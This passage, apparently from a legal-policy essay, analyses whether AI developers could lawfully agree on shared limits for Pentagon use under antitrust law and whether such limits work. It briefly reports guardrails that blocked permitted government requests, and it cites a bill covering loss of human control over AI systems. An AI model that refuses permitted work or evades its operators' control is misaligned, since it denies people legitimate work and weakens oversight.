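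### Four ways to hold the same limit

The precedents don't all point the same way, but they make it possible to rank the main options.

| What the developers do | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each publishes its own limit | Safe | Nobody has agreed to anything |
| One chief executive publicly urges the others to follow | Doubtful | Rivals that follow may seem to have accepted an invitation |
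| An industry body issues a voluntary model clause | Doubtful, though fairly safe with an open process | Competitors write the clause together, but each decides alone whether to use it |
| They sign a promise not to sell without the clause | Dangerous | The promise is itself an agreement, and it takes away the buyer's alternatives |

*Twombly* protects limits that companies adopt separately, even if the policies are identical and appear in the same week. For example, three companies limited sales of face recognition in June 2020, when that month's protests gave each of them a reason to act. A developer should be able to give its own reasons and should avoid making its limit conditional, because a statement like "We will refuse as long as Google refuses" invites Google to reply. Unfortunately, a seller in the assurance game would most like to make that kind of conditional promise.

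Companies take on some antitrust risk when they make public commitments through a shared organization. Texas and other Republican-led states are suing BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, three asset managers with large holdings in coal companies, for allegedly conspiring to reduce coal output. Corso's *Texas-Led AGs Defend BlackRock Coal Investments Suit* (2025) reports that the states treat BlackRock's public climate commitments as evidence of the conspiracy. The FTC and the Justice Department supported the states in May 2025, arguing that public, industry-wide initiatives can break antitrust law even when companies justify them on social grounds. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC File Statement of Interest Supporting Antitrust Lawsuit Against Asset* notes that the agencies ruled out sustainability as a defense.

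The judge refused to dismiss the case, but he has not found that the managers conspired. A post on a Columbia Law School blog explains that he had to take the states' allegations as true at that stage, including the allegation that the managers joined climate alliances whose goals would necessarily reduce coal output. Developers that joined an "alliance for AI red lines" would give a hostile attorney general the same kind of material for a complaint, and much more of it than if each company posted a policy on its own website.

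If Amodei had gone on television in February and urged Google, OpenAI and xAI by name to refuse the Pentagon's terms, and they had ignored him, there would have been no agreement and so no violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. But the FTC Act bans unfair methods of competition, and the FTC can use it against an invitation to collude even if no one accepts. It did so in 2006 against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Valassis's chief executive had used a public call with investors to tell its only rival, in effect, that Valassis would end their price war if the rival left its customers alone.

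If the other developers followed, the appeal would look much like the letter in *Interstate Circuit*. Each would know that the others had received the same request, and each would lose business by complying alone. The developers would answer that Amodei was speaking about public policy, that each had its own objections to mass surveillance, and that the executive's remark in *Twombly* had proved nothing. They might well win, especially if their policies differed in wording and timing. An appeal to Congress or the public carries less legal risk than an appeal to named competitors, and the riskiest kind proposes what everyone should tell the customer.

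Altman came fairly close to this without much legal risk. eWeek's *Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed* reports that he said on television that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic. Stating one's own position is not an invitation to collude, and OpenAI signed the Pentagon deal soon afterward, which was strong evidence that it had not agreed to refuse one.

An FTC speech on trade associations said that cooperation among competitors rings bells at the enforcement agencies, "sometimes very loudly", but acknowledged that such agreements can help competition, harm it or do neither. A voluntary model clause that carefully defines "mass surveillance" could help competition. It would save each developer from having to draft its own and let the Pentagon see exactly how two vendors' terms differ.

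*Allied Tube* suggests that the body should admit buyers, independent experts and developers that dislike the clause, and should not let the companies with the most to gain control the vote. Members should not discuss who will adopt the clause or how they will negotiate with the Pentagon. The body should not punish developers that leave the clause out, and should be careful about calling them unethical, because after the engineers lost, the courts barred their association from publishing any opinion that implied competitive bidding was unethical. The UNIDIR guidelines look fairly safe by this standard, because a UN institute runs the project and contributors commit to nothing.

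Developers might adopt a clause independently and later agree with each other to keep it. If six developers adopted the same clause within a month and then all rejected the same Pentagon counteroffer, a plaintiff would request the minutes of every meeting to look for evidence that they had coordinated.

If the developers have signed a written promise, the plaintiff doesn't need to infer an agreement. It would ask for the per se rule, citing the lawyers' boycott and beer wholesalers cases. The developers would cite *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* and the dentists' case, and add that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to types of arrangement they have little experience with. The developers have a reasonable chance of winning that argument.

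The developers would then probably lose under the rule of reason. The Pentagon could show that it wanted unrestricted models and that the agreement left it with worse choices. National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States would bar most of the developers' safety arguments, and letting each developer set its own policy would be an obvious less restrictive alternative. If the Pentagon proved a loss of $100 million, every signer would be liable for the full tripled amount of $300 million.

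Under the rule of reason, the signers' best remaining defense would be that they lack market power. That would be true if xAI and the makers of open-weight models stayed out of the agreement and the Pentagon could easily switch to them. The agreement would then do little harm, but it also wouldn't stop the Pentagon from getting what it wanted.

In his article on development pauses, Felstead observes that commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defection make a pause effective but also establish that an anticompetitive agreement exists. The same would be true of the stronger design, in which developers pay deposits and submit to an inspector. The inspector's reports would show that each company knew what the others were doing. The deposits would show that the companies expected one another to be tempted to defect, and so that refusing the government's terms was against each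 one's immediate interest. Removing these features lowers the legal risk, but then a developer that needs to be 67 percent sure its rivals will also refuse can only guess whether they will.

### Why a pause in development is a different case

Most recent writing on antitrust and AI safety is about agreements to slow or pause development. Felstead considers four versions of a pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed earlier. In the mildest, each lab pauses voluntarily under public pressure, and Felstead sees little antitrust risk. Felstead sees considerable risk in a version where the labs sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The risk is intermediate, in Felstead's view, if each lab signs with the same outside auditor, who would tell all of them to stop when one model failed. In the last version, a law requires the pause, and obeying it would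 not violate antitrust law.

This ranking carries over to use restrictions fairly well, since the main question in both cases is whether the companies have agreed. The problem of using safety as a defense also carries over. Felstead suggests that a court might be more receptive to this defense for frontier AI, because its worst risks fall on people who are not party to any transaction. People under surveillance are also not party to the transaction.

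A pause keeps new models from every customer, so it is easy to describe as a restriction on output, which courts normally condemn per se. But developers that agreed only on the two restrictions would still build and sell their best models to everyone, including the Pentagon, which would lose only two uses. That should make the per se rule less likely to apply, although a plaintiff could still define the output as "unrestricted models for classified networks" and argue that the agreement cut it to zero.

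An auditor might also work better for use restrictions than for a pause. Under a pause, one lab's failed test stops work at all the others, and this link between competitors makes the auditor's role suspicious. A use restriction needs no such link, because each developer could promise an auditor to keep its own limit whatever the others did, and the auditor could publish whether each had kept its promise. A court might still see the auditor as similar to the theater manager in *Interstate Circuit*, who coordinated the distributors without their having to speak to one another.

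In other ways an agreement on terms of use carries more legal risk than an agreement to pause. A pause would do a little harm to each of millions of customers, who would struggle to prove what they had lost. An agreement to refuse the Pentagon's terms would hurt a single customer that has its own lawyers, can demand triple damages and belongs to the same government as the prosecutors. The administration called Anthropic a security risk for refusing alone, so it seems unlikely to overlook four companies agreeing to refuse.

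### Law and the fear of lawsuits

Writers disagree about how much the law itself, rather than uncertainty about it, is the obstacle. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that uncertainty can deter companies even if most safety collaborations would survive in court. He suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic used only publicly released models when they tested each other's models for safety problems in 2025. A company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation, class actions, and action by state attorneys general, whom the federal government doesn't control.

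Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, worries more about collaborations between companies than about antitrust law discouraging them. She examined Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive early access to its Mythos model to fix weaknesses in critical software. She warned that sharing information within the group could by itself violate Section 1, and that shutting out rivals could even be illegal per se. She argues that suspicion of such collaborations is healthy because safety can serve as a cover for an ordinary cartel.

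Anthropic and its partners, including Google, went ahead with Glasswing, which also suggests that fear of antitrust law doesn't stop companies from cooperating when they badly want to. In the Pentagon talks, thezvi reported, OpenAI felt that antitrust law barred it from comparing terms with Anthropic. This caution was sensible because two sellers would have been privately discussing how to bargain with the same customer. But the law did not stop OpenAI from publishing its proposed terms before it signed, or from refusing on its own. Antitrust law is therefore a much better explanation for why the two companies never talked than for why OpenAI accepted.

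For a developer that did want a pact, fear of an antitrust case may be almost as much of an obstacle as an actual prohibition. In the earlier assurance game, each seller got 10 if both kept the limit and 8 if it gave way alone. Suppose that joining a pact carries a 5 percent chance of a judgment that costs each seller 50. The expected cost is 2.5, which reduces the value of joining to 7.5, so a seller does better by giving way even if it is certain its rival will hold. The game is again a prisoner's dilemma. Legal fees of 2.5 would have the same effect, even in a case the sellers were sure to win.

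## Exemptions and official guidance for coordination between AI developers

Developers that want to keep the same use restriction could seek protection from antitrust law before they agree to anything. Four ways to do this already exist, at least formally, and a bill in Congress would add a fifth.

| Route | What the government has to do | Who could still sue |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) publish them | States and private plaintiffs, and the agencies if they change their minds |
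| Business review letter | The Justice Department answers a request | The same |
| Joint research and standards laws | Receive a notice | Anyone, but usually only for actual damages |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | An agency sponsors it and the Attorney General approves it | Anyone, but companies that stayed within the agreement have a defense |
| New exemption | Congress passes it, and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto | Depends on the text |

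### Guidelines and review letters

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on how they judge joint projects between competitors. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. On February 23, 2026, they asked the public whether to write new ones, and took comments until April 24. The revision was still under way in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts what it should contain. Several wanted the agencies to bring back safe harbors, which describe conduct that the agencies will ordinarily not challenge.

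Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, asked the antitrust agencies to create safe harbors for AI in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026). The safe harbors would protect joint research, shared infrastructure, some exchanges of information, and standards work with "objective technical and safety goals". That standards work might include a common definition of "mass surveillance" or a shared test of how often a model picks the wrong target.

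Abbott's proposal would not cover a joint refusal of the Pentagon's terms. It would exclude plain agreements on output or customers, and any restraint unrelated to a legitimate joint project. Developers that only promised each other to turn down the terms would have no such project. The proposal would also let companies cooperate to keep AI away from "bad actors", but the agencies are very unlikely to put the Department of Defense in that category.

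Guidelines also don't bind courts, states or private plaintiffs. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article by Tim Schnabel and Crane, uses cybersecurity as an example. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained unsure, and 20 months later Congress had to pass the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act.

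A business review letter is more specific. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Schnabel and Crane object that an answer often takes months, which is too slow when researchers have found an urgent security problem. The delay matters less for use restrictions, because developers could ask well before negotiating a contract.

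The developers would have other reasons to hesitate before asking the Justice Department. It normally publishes both the request and its answer, so the Pentagon would learn what its suppliers were planning. An unfavorable answer could leave the developers worse off than if they had never asked, because a later plaintiff would quote it. Even a favorable answer would not stop a state attorney general from suing.

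### Joint research and standards bodies

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the venture notifies the Justice Department and the FTC, a plaintiff who wins can usually collect only actual damages rather than triple damages.

Such partial protection could be enough to make a pact worth joining. In the earlier example, a 5 percent chance of a judgment costing 50 cut the value of joining from 10 to 7.5, less than the 8 a seller got by giving way alone. If the judgment were a third as large, the value would be about 9.2, and holding would again be worthwhile for a seller at least 77 percent sure that its rival would hold too. Guidelines or a review letter could have a similar effect by making a judgment less likely. With a judgment of 50, joining beats giving way alone as long as the chance of a judgment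 is below 4 percent.

But the Act mostly excludes agreements about how the members sell their own products, and a promise to refuse certain contracts is such an agreement. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could instead use the Act to do together some of the reliability research that Anthropic had offered to do with the Pentagon, and publish how often their models fail. Each company could then decide alone what to sell. The research would help with the weapons restriction but do little for the surveillance restriction.

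A 2004 law extended similar protection to standards bodies whose procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals. Companies that take part remain under the ordinary rules, so the law could limit the legal exposure of an organization that drafted a model clause but not that of the developers that adopted it.

### Voluntary agreements for national defense

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also allows competitors to cooperate. If the president or a delegated official finds a possible direct threat to national defense, the government can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement. The Attorney General must consult the FTC's chair and find that nothing less anticompetitive would achieve the agreement's purpose. Companies that act within the agreement have a defense against civil and criminal antitrust claims. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management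 Agency used this power to let medical suppliers coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic.

This route gives the strongest protection of the existing ones, but it is the least suited to a use restriction. It exists to help supply the country's defense, whereas the developers would be agreeing to withhold something the military had asked for. A future defense secretary who thought language models too unreliable for autonomous weapons could conceivably sponsor an agreement to keep them out, but could get the same result by not buying weapons that use them.

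### The bill in Congress

On July 23, 2026, two senators and two representatives, from both parties, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) and a House counterpart. Their main concern was distillation, in which a foreign lab collects a model's answers in bulk and trains a rival model on them. The bill lists six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or weaponization of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, where this seriously threatens national security
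- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a large loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the risks above
- weak security that creates one of the risks above or lets one of the four countries in

Companies could exchange information about these risks. They could also agree to reduce the risks by delaying or limiting the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI, if they first sent the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

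One could argue from the word "use" that the bill covers use restrictions. That argument doesn't work for restrictions on surveillance, because none of the six risks involves a government watching its own citizens. Anthropic and OpenAI could not rely on the bill to agree to ban analysis of purchased location data on Americans.

The developers would have a better argument about autonomous weapons. If a drone chooses its own targets after losing its radio link, its operator can no longer supervise it or switch it off, which sounds like the fourth risk. The Pentagon would answer that a commander who deliberately launches such a drone has exercised control over it, and that the bill is about systems that escape their operators. The text supports both sides, because it lists "unauthorized, deceptive, evasive, or malicious activity" by the AI as part of the risk but does not limit the risk to such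 activity.

Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that, apart from an insubstantial part, their only purpose was to reduce the listed risks. A developer that also thought autonomous killing was wrong, or wanted to keep its engineers from resigning, might fail this test. Anthropic's engineering argument fits the requirement better than a moral one would, but its executives have publicly made both kinds of argument about military use.

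The bill's sponsors promised protection against anticompetitive behavior, and the text rules out price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts, but only for the exchange of information. The part that lets companies agree on delays and limits has no such list, so the bill does not expressly exclude a joint refusal to sell. The omission may be deliberate. Schnabel and Crane note that an agreement to hold back a new model could look like a restriction on output, and a bill that forbade everything resembling a boycott might not have protected any delays.

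A court could still stop an agreement made in good faith if the Attorney General showed that it was likely to increase the listed risks overall. In a case about weapons, the government would probably argue that if American forces had worse AI, China would be freer to use its own. A judge would have to weigh that military prediction, and the D.C. Circuit showed in Anthropic's case how much it defers to the secretary on such predictions.

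The bill's supporters don't seem to expect it to protect a refusal of Pentagon terms. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists endorsers including Google and the America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon against Anthropic in court. Schnabel and Crane's examples are about countering distillation and giving the government earlier access to new models. Their organization, the Law Reform Institute, developed an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors on this one, so they are not neutral.

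Both versions went to the judiciary committees, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026) and *H.R. 9914 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026), and neither seems to have moved since. If they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. ArcaMax reported that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency had helped to delay the long-term renewal of the cybersecurity law that served as their model.

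### Approval from the customer's own government

Developers that asked the Justice Department about a shared use restriction would be planning to resist another part of the same government, unlike most companies that ask it about a joint project. The president, who would have to find that national defense is threatened or sign an exemption, ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The Justice Department, which would answer a request for a review letter, defended that order in court.

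The Antitrust Division has at times kept some distance from the White House, but that distance has shrunk. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took over direct oversight of the division without a formal announcement. Woodward later defended political appointees' role in antitrust enforcement and called it "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*. A developer could not count on career lawyers to judge its plan to coordinate with rivals on competition grounds alone.

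The July bill would rely heavily on the Antitrust Division, the only office that would receive companies' notices. An earlier version, a June amendment by Representative Bob Latta that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted, would have sent them to the FTC as well. Under the July bill, the division must keep the notices from the public and may use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Read literally, that would stop the division from passing the developers' plans to Pentagon negotiators, though the Pentagon would find out anyway as soon as the developers refused its terms.

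An executive branch with this power would probably use it selectively. It could approve coordination it likes, such as action against Chinese distillation, and discourage coordination against its own contract terms. Approval might even make developers less likely to refuse those terms. If they depended on the Justice Department's goodwill to keep sharing information about dangerous capabilities, each would have one more thing to lose in a dispute with the Pentagon, and its safety staff might care more about that sharing than about the dispute.

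The joint research and standards laws avoid this problem because companies only have to give notice, but they clearly don't cover a joint refusal. Congress could also avoid it by passing a statute that protects agreements on named government uses without requiring anyone's approval. Such a statute would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. A Congress with that many votes could instead ban fully autonomous weapons or the purchase of Americans' data, and the ban would bind xAI and the makers of open-weight models as well as the developers willing to refuse. An exemption makes more sense as a compromise for legislators who won't forbid a use themselves but would let companies decline it together.

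### The dispute over an exemption

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the leading AI developers to cooperate on the pace of development. He wrote that the government should mediate their discussions or at least allow them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He sought the waiver to slow AI development, not to restrict what governments do with it. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports both statements.

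The request seems to have grown, or at least officials came to see it as larger. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described requests to both Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" that would permit a coordinated slowdown. It is unclear whether either version would have allowed Anthropic and OpenAI to compare their Pentagon terms. Amodei's waiver would have covered that only if the government had agreed to treat it as a safety conversation.

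The response in Washington was mostly hostile. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican and frequent critic of technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for companies this powerful.

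Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but the two requests are compatible. A company that sincerely wanted binding rules might also want permission to act with its rivals until Congress wrote them. The "moat-digging" charge, that the leading companies want to keep smaller ones out, depends on the terms of the agreement. If only the four leaders slowed down, smaller rivals would catch up. An agreement would keep them out only if it came with rules they could not afford to follow. The charge would be weaker still against a shared use restriction, because developers that turn down military work leave it for their competitors.

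Some critics outside government shared the administration's view of the companies' motives but agreed with it on little else. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed another structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thought the companies mostly didn't need what they were asking for. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he argued that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

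For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its experts in November about agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, and several recommended business review letters or advisory opinions. "But please, no exemption," wrote one, who also wished for more confidence in today's agencies. Another warned that letting officials weigh safety against lost competition would conflict with *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) and lead to weighing every other social goal as well. The answers are anonymous and the Chamber did not say how many it received, so they are more useful as examples of arguments than as a poll.

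Supporters of an exemption reply that companies are already avoiding useful work. Schnabel and Crane cite Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, who testified that antitrust concerns had made the forum's members cautious even in discussing how to detect distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. This is good evidence that the law discourages some cooperation. But other joint work, such as Project Glasswing, has gone ahead. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks without an exemption.

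### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in the Northern District of California on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. Anthropic had won its case against the government in the same court three weeks earlier. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

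The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products, violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act and giving subscribers less for their money. They say Amodei's essay was the offer and that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly accepted it the same day. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

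Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, pointed out that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' own words, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't need to, since sincerity is not a defense. They accept that each company may slow down alone, and that all may lobby for regulation or an exemption.

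The companies' best defense is probably that they agreed only on an opinion, since saying that AI should advance more slowly does not commit anyone to delay a particular model by a particular number of months. Lehane's remark may hurt them more than the public posts because it suggests that the companies had been dealing with each other directly, but a few weeks of joint work on safety testing would be easy to defend. The subscribers would also have to prove that they received worse models than they would have otherwise, which is hard when the products kept improving.

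As of early December, no court seems to have ruled on the complaint. If it survives a motion to dismiss, public statements about use restrictions will look riskier too. If Google and OpenAI had answered Anthropic's refusal in February with matching public promises, and then kept them, a plaintiff could have alleged the same pattern of offer and acceptance.

According to Stan, the plaintiffs also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, developers that want a shared limit on government use would have reason to settle the legal question before announcing anything. A developer that publicly asks for permission, fails to get it and then keeps the same limit as its rivals will have given plaintiffs evidence against it, even if it would have kept the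 limit alone.

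## Whether the limits change what the military does

Even if every developer could lawfully put the same restriction in its contracts, the restriction would still have to change what analysts and commanders do on a classified network. It could do so through the contract, refusals trained into the model, filters on users' requests, control over where the model runs, or staff who can see the work.

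### How a limit reaches a classified network

A contract clause depends on the customer obeying it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's usage policy for the military as "a purely contractual limit". Since Anthropic couldn't see the Department's prompts, it would have learned of a breach only from a contractor, a whistleblower or the press. It could then have complained, sued or withheld its next model, but the copy the Department already had would have kept working. A lawsuit would also have been hard to win, because most of the evidence would be classified.

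A model trained to refuse a forbidden use can do so without human monitoring, but only if it can recognize that use from its input. A request to list where a phone spent each night looks the same whether the phone belongs to a foreign agent or is one of a million American phones on a list. A model that labels vehicles in a video feed may receive no information showing that a weapon will fire based on its labels.

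The Department can also find refusals before a new Claude model is in use, because cloud providers and the Department test each one before approving it, using prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests and only responds to feedback. If a new model refused too much, the Department could ask for a fix and keep using the old one in the meantime, though the D.C. Circuit majority pointed out that it couldn't do so forever.

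The commercial version of Claude has filters that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only has a system that scores each prompt for risk. Anthropic can't read the scores, and the system can't block anything. Someone on the government's side could presumably use the scores to look for misuse, but they would be enforcing a supplier's rule against colleagues. OpenAI says it can update its own filters and use them to check for breaches. If so, filters like these would be the only one of the five methods that both detects a forbidden use and stops it.

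A developer that hosts its own model can at least cut off the service. Anthropic gave up that option by handing over the finished model, while OpenAI tried to keep it by insisting on cloud deployment. But the Department fears that a developer will cut off service during an operation, and since June a presidential memorandum has forbidden this without the government's approval.

Engineers with security clearances may be the only people at a developer who would recognize a forbidden use, because they know what a task is for. But they generally can't discuss classified work with colleagues who lack clearance, so their chief executive might never hear about the misuse. The engineers could report it to an inspector general or Congress, or refuse to continue the work.

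Better enforcement makes a restriction more effective but also gives the Department more reason to object to it. Anthropic won in California partly by proving that it had no technical means of enforcing its policy. If it had been able to monitor the Department's prompts and block those that violated the policy, its restrictions would have been much more effective, but its claim to pose no operational risk would have been much weaker.

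### Tasks that Claude refused

The best official evidence that a limit stopped anything comes from the D.C. Circuit's September opinion. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. The strength of this evidence depends on what those tasks were.

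In California, the government repeatedly cited the 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Parloff (2026), who followed the July hearing live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, reports that the government's lawyer said the incident showed what the Department feared, because a guardrail had interfered with a permitted request. But the CDC was using the commercial model, and its work has nothing to do with autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. If the appeals court had this incident in mind, the refusals were mistakes unrelated to the two restrictions.

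Military users may have met refusals too. In February an official complained to Axios that it was unworkable to have Claude "unexpectedly block certain applications", which could mean that this had happened or that the official feared it would. Anthropic told the California court that, apart from the negotiations over usage restrictions, government customers had only praised Claude's performance, and the government did not dispute this. Katsas concluded that the Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might in the future change Claude's design to stop it from performing national security functions, as quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

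The Department seems to care about trained refusals, however rare they were. OpenAI's own account of the disputed contract draft confirms that the Department had asked it for models with "minimal refusal rates". The Department's lawyer, however, told Lin that it had never asked Anthropic for a special model and only wanted to use the product without outside limits.

The appeals court also mentioned a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. Michael wrote in his March memorandum that the use was "clearly permitted" under the terms Anthropic had agreed with the contractor. At the July hearing, Lin asked whether the Anthropic executive might only have been asking if Claude was a good tool for the job. The government's lawyer said the record ruled this out and that the executive had questioned whether the use was proper, but he would not describe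 the question in public. Anthropic's lawyer replied that nobody had taken any step to interfere. Both sides therefore accept that the operation went ahead with Claude, and the episode mainly shows that a developer's question about a use can cause a serious dispute.

The evidence that the surveillance restriction blocked something is better, but it comes from outside the military. In September 2025, Semafor reported that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies because its policy ruled out some surveillance of Americans. The policy affected agencies including the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. It is unclear what the contractors did next, and they may have bought another model.

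### Venezuela, Iran and Minab

The military used Claude for many purposes that the restrictions did not cover. The D.C. Circuit wrote in April that the Department had begun using it in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". Axios reported that the military used Claude, through Palantir, in one of these operations, the January raid that captured Maduro.

A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude was used in the raid, in a way that implied disapproval because people had been shot. Anthropic flatly denied this and said it had discussed such matters with partners only in routine technical conversations. If the official was right, Anthropic had little visibility into how the military used Claude, since its executive had to ask another company whether it was used in the raid.

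The Department kept using Claude in the war with Iran for months after calling it a security risk. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that the military said humans make the final decisions. If they do, the weapons restriction did not apply, no matter how much of the targeting work the AI did.

The hardest case is a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Amnesty International called it an unlawful American strike and said it killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Human Rights Watch called for a war crimes investigation. In June 2026, Bloomberg asked Amodei about Claude's reported role in the military's targeting systems. He said Anthropic did not know whether Claude had been used in connection with the strike, but that any such use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

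Amodei's answer seems to be a correct reading of the two restrictions. The weapons restriction requires a human in the loop, but it does not require the human to be careful or the target to be lawful. An officer who approves a list of a hundred targets after a few seconds on each is still in the loop. The surveillance restriction protects Americans at home, so it does not cover intelligence about a building in Iran. Neither restriction was written to prevent AI from contributing to civilian deaths, which some people hoped Anthropic's limits would do.

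The restrictions may still have value, since Anthropic always described them as narrow. But most of the harm a military could do with a language model in 2026 lay outside them.

### The right comparison

A limit's effect is the difference between what the Department does under it and what it would have done without it, measured after the Department has had time to switch to another product. If the Department never builds a fully autonomous weapon around Claude, we can't conclude from that alone that the limit had an effect, because the Department might not have built one anyway or might have built one around Grok instead.

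When substitutes are easy to find, a developer gains fairly little by enforcing its own limit better. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the Department would adopt some use if no developer objected, and a 50 percent chance that Anthropic's limit would keep Claude out of that use. Suppose also that if the limit does keep Claude out, there is a 90 percent chance that another product can do the job. The chance that the limit prevents the use is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1.5 percent. Perfect enforcement would double this to 3 percent. If enforcement stayed the same but the chance of finding another product fell to 50 percent, the figure would be 7.5 percent.

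Drug companies have tried similar limits on American states that execute prisoners. In 2011 Hospira, the only American maker of the anesthetic that most of these states used, stopped producing it. The Danish company Lundbeck then restricted sales of pentobarbital, which several states had adopted instead, and Pfizer did the same with its own drugs in 2016. Texas bought pentobarbital from pharmacies that mix drugs to order and kept executing people. Oklahoma tried another sedative, midazolam, and in 2014 one prisoner took about 43 minutes to die. Ohio has not executed anyone since 2018, and its governor has cited the difficulty of getting drugs.

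The restrictions apparently changed a lot in Ohio and little in Texas, and they may have made things worse in Oklahoma. Much depended on how determined each state was to carry on. The Pentagon seems more like Texas, and it can find suppliers more easily because several of the best AI companies are openly willing to sell to it.

### Fully autonomous weapons

NTD reported that the Department said it did not intend either of the restricted uses. That is fairly believable for weapons, although officials had an obvious reason to say it during the dispute. Autonomous weapons mostly need small, fast programs that recognize objects and steer, and large language models are poorly suited to those tasks. The Navy's Phalanx gun has been able to find and shoot incoming missiles by itself since the 1980s.

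Directive 3000.09 also requires the Department's under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve both the development and the fielding of most weapons that would select and engage targets without further human intervention. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, must also approve development. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent. The procedure requires realistic testing, but the people who run it work for Hegseth and can change it.

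If Claude is too unreliable to choose targets, as Anthropic argues, the company's restriction seems to add little to a procedure of this kind. Honest testing should reveal the problem, and the Department would then reject the weapon even without the restriction. If the testing is careless, the Department could approve a weapon that uses a rival's equally unreliable model. The restriction makes a difference only if the testing is careless and no rival model looks good enough.

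One important exception is that Anthropic knows things about how Claude fails that outside testers may miss. Amodei offered explanations of such failures in his January email to Michael, and a tester who reads them may look harder for the same faults in other models. But Anthropic could give that warning without any restriction in its contract.

### Purchased data about Americans

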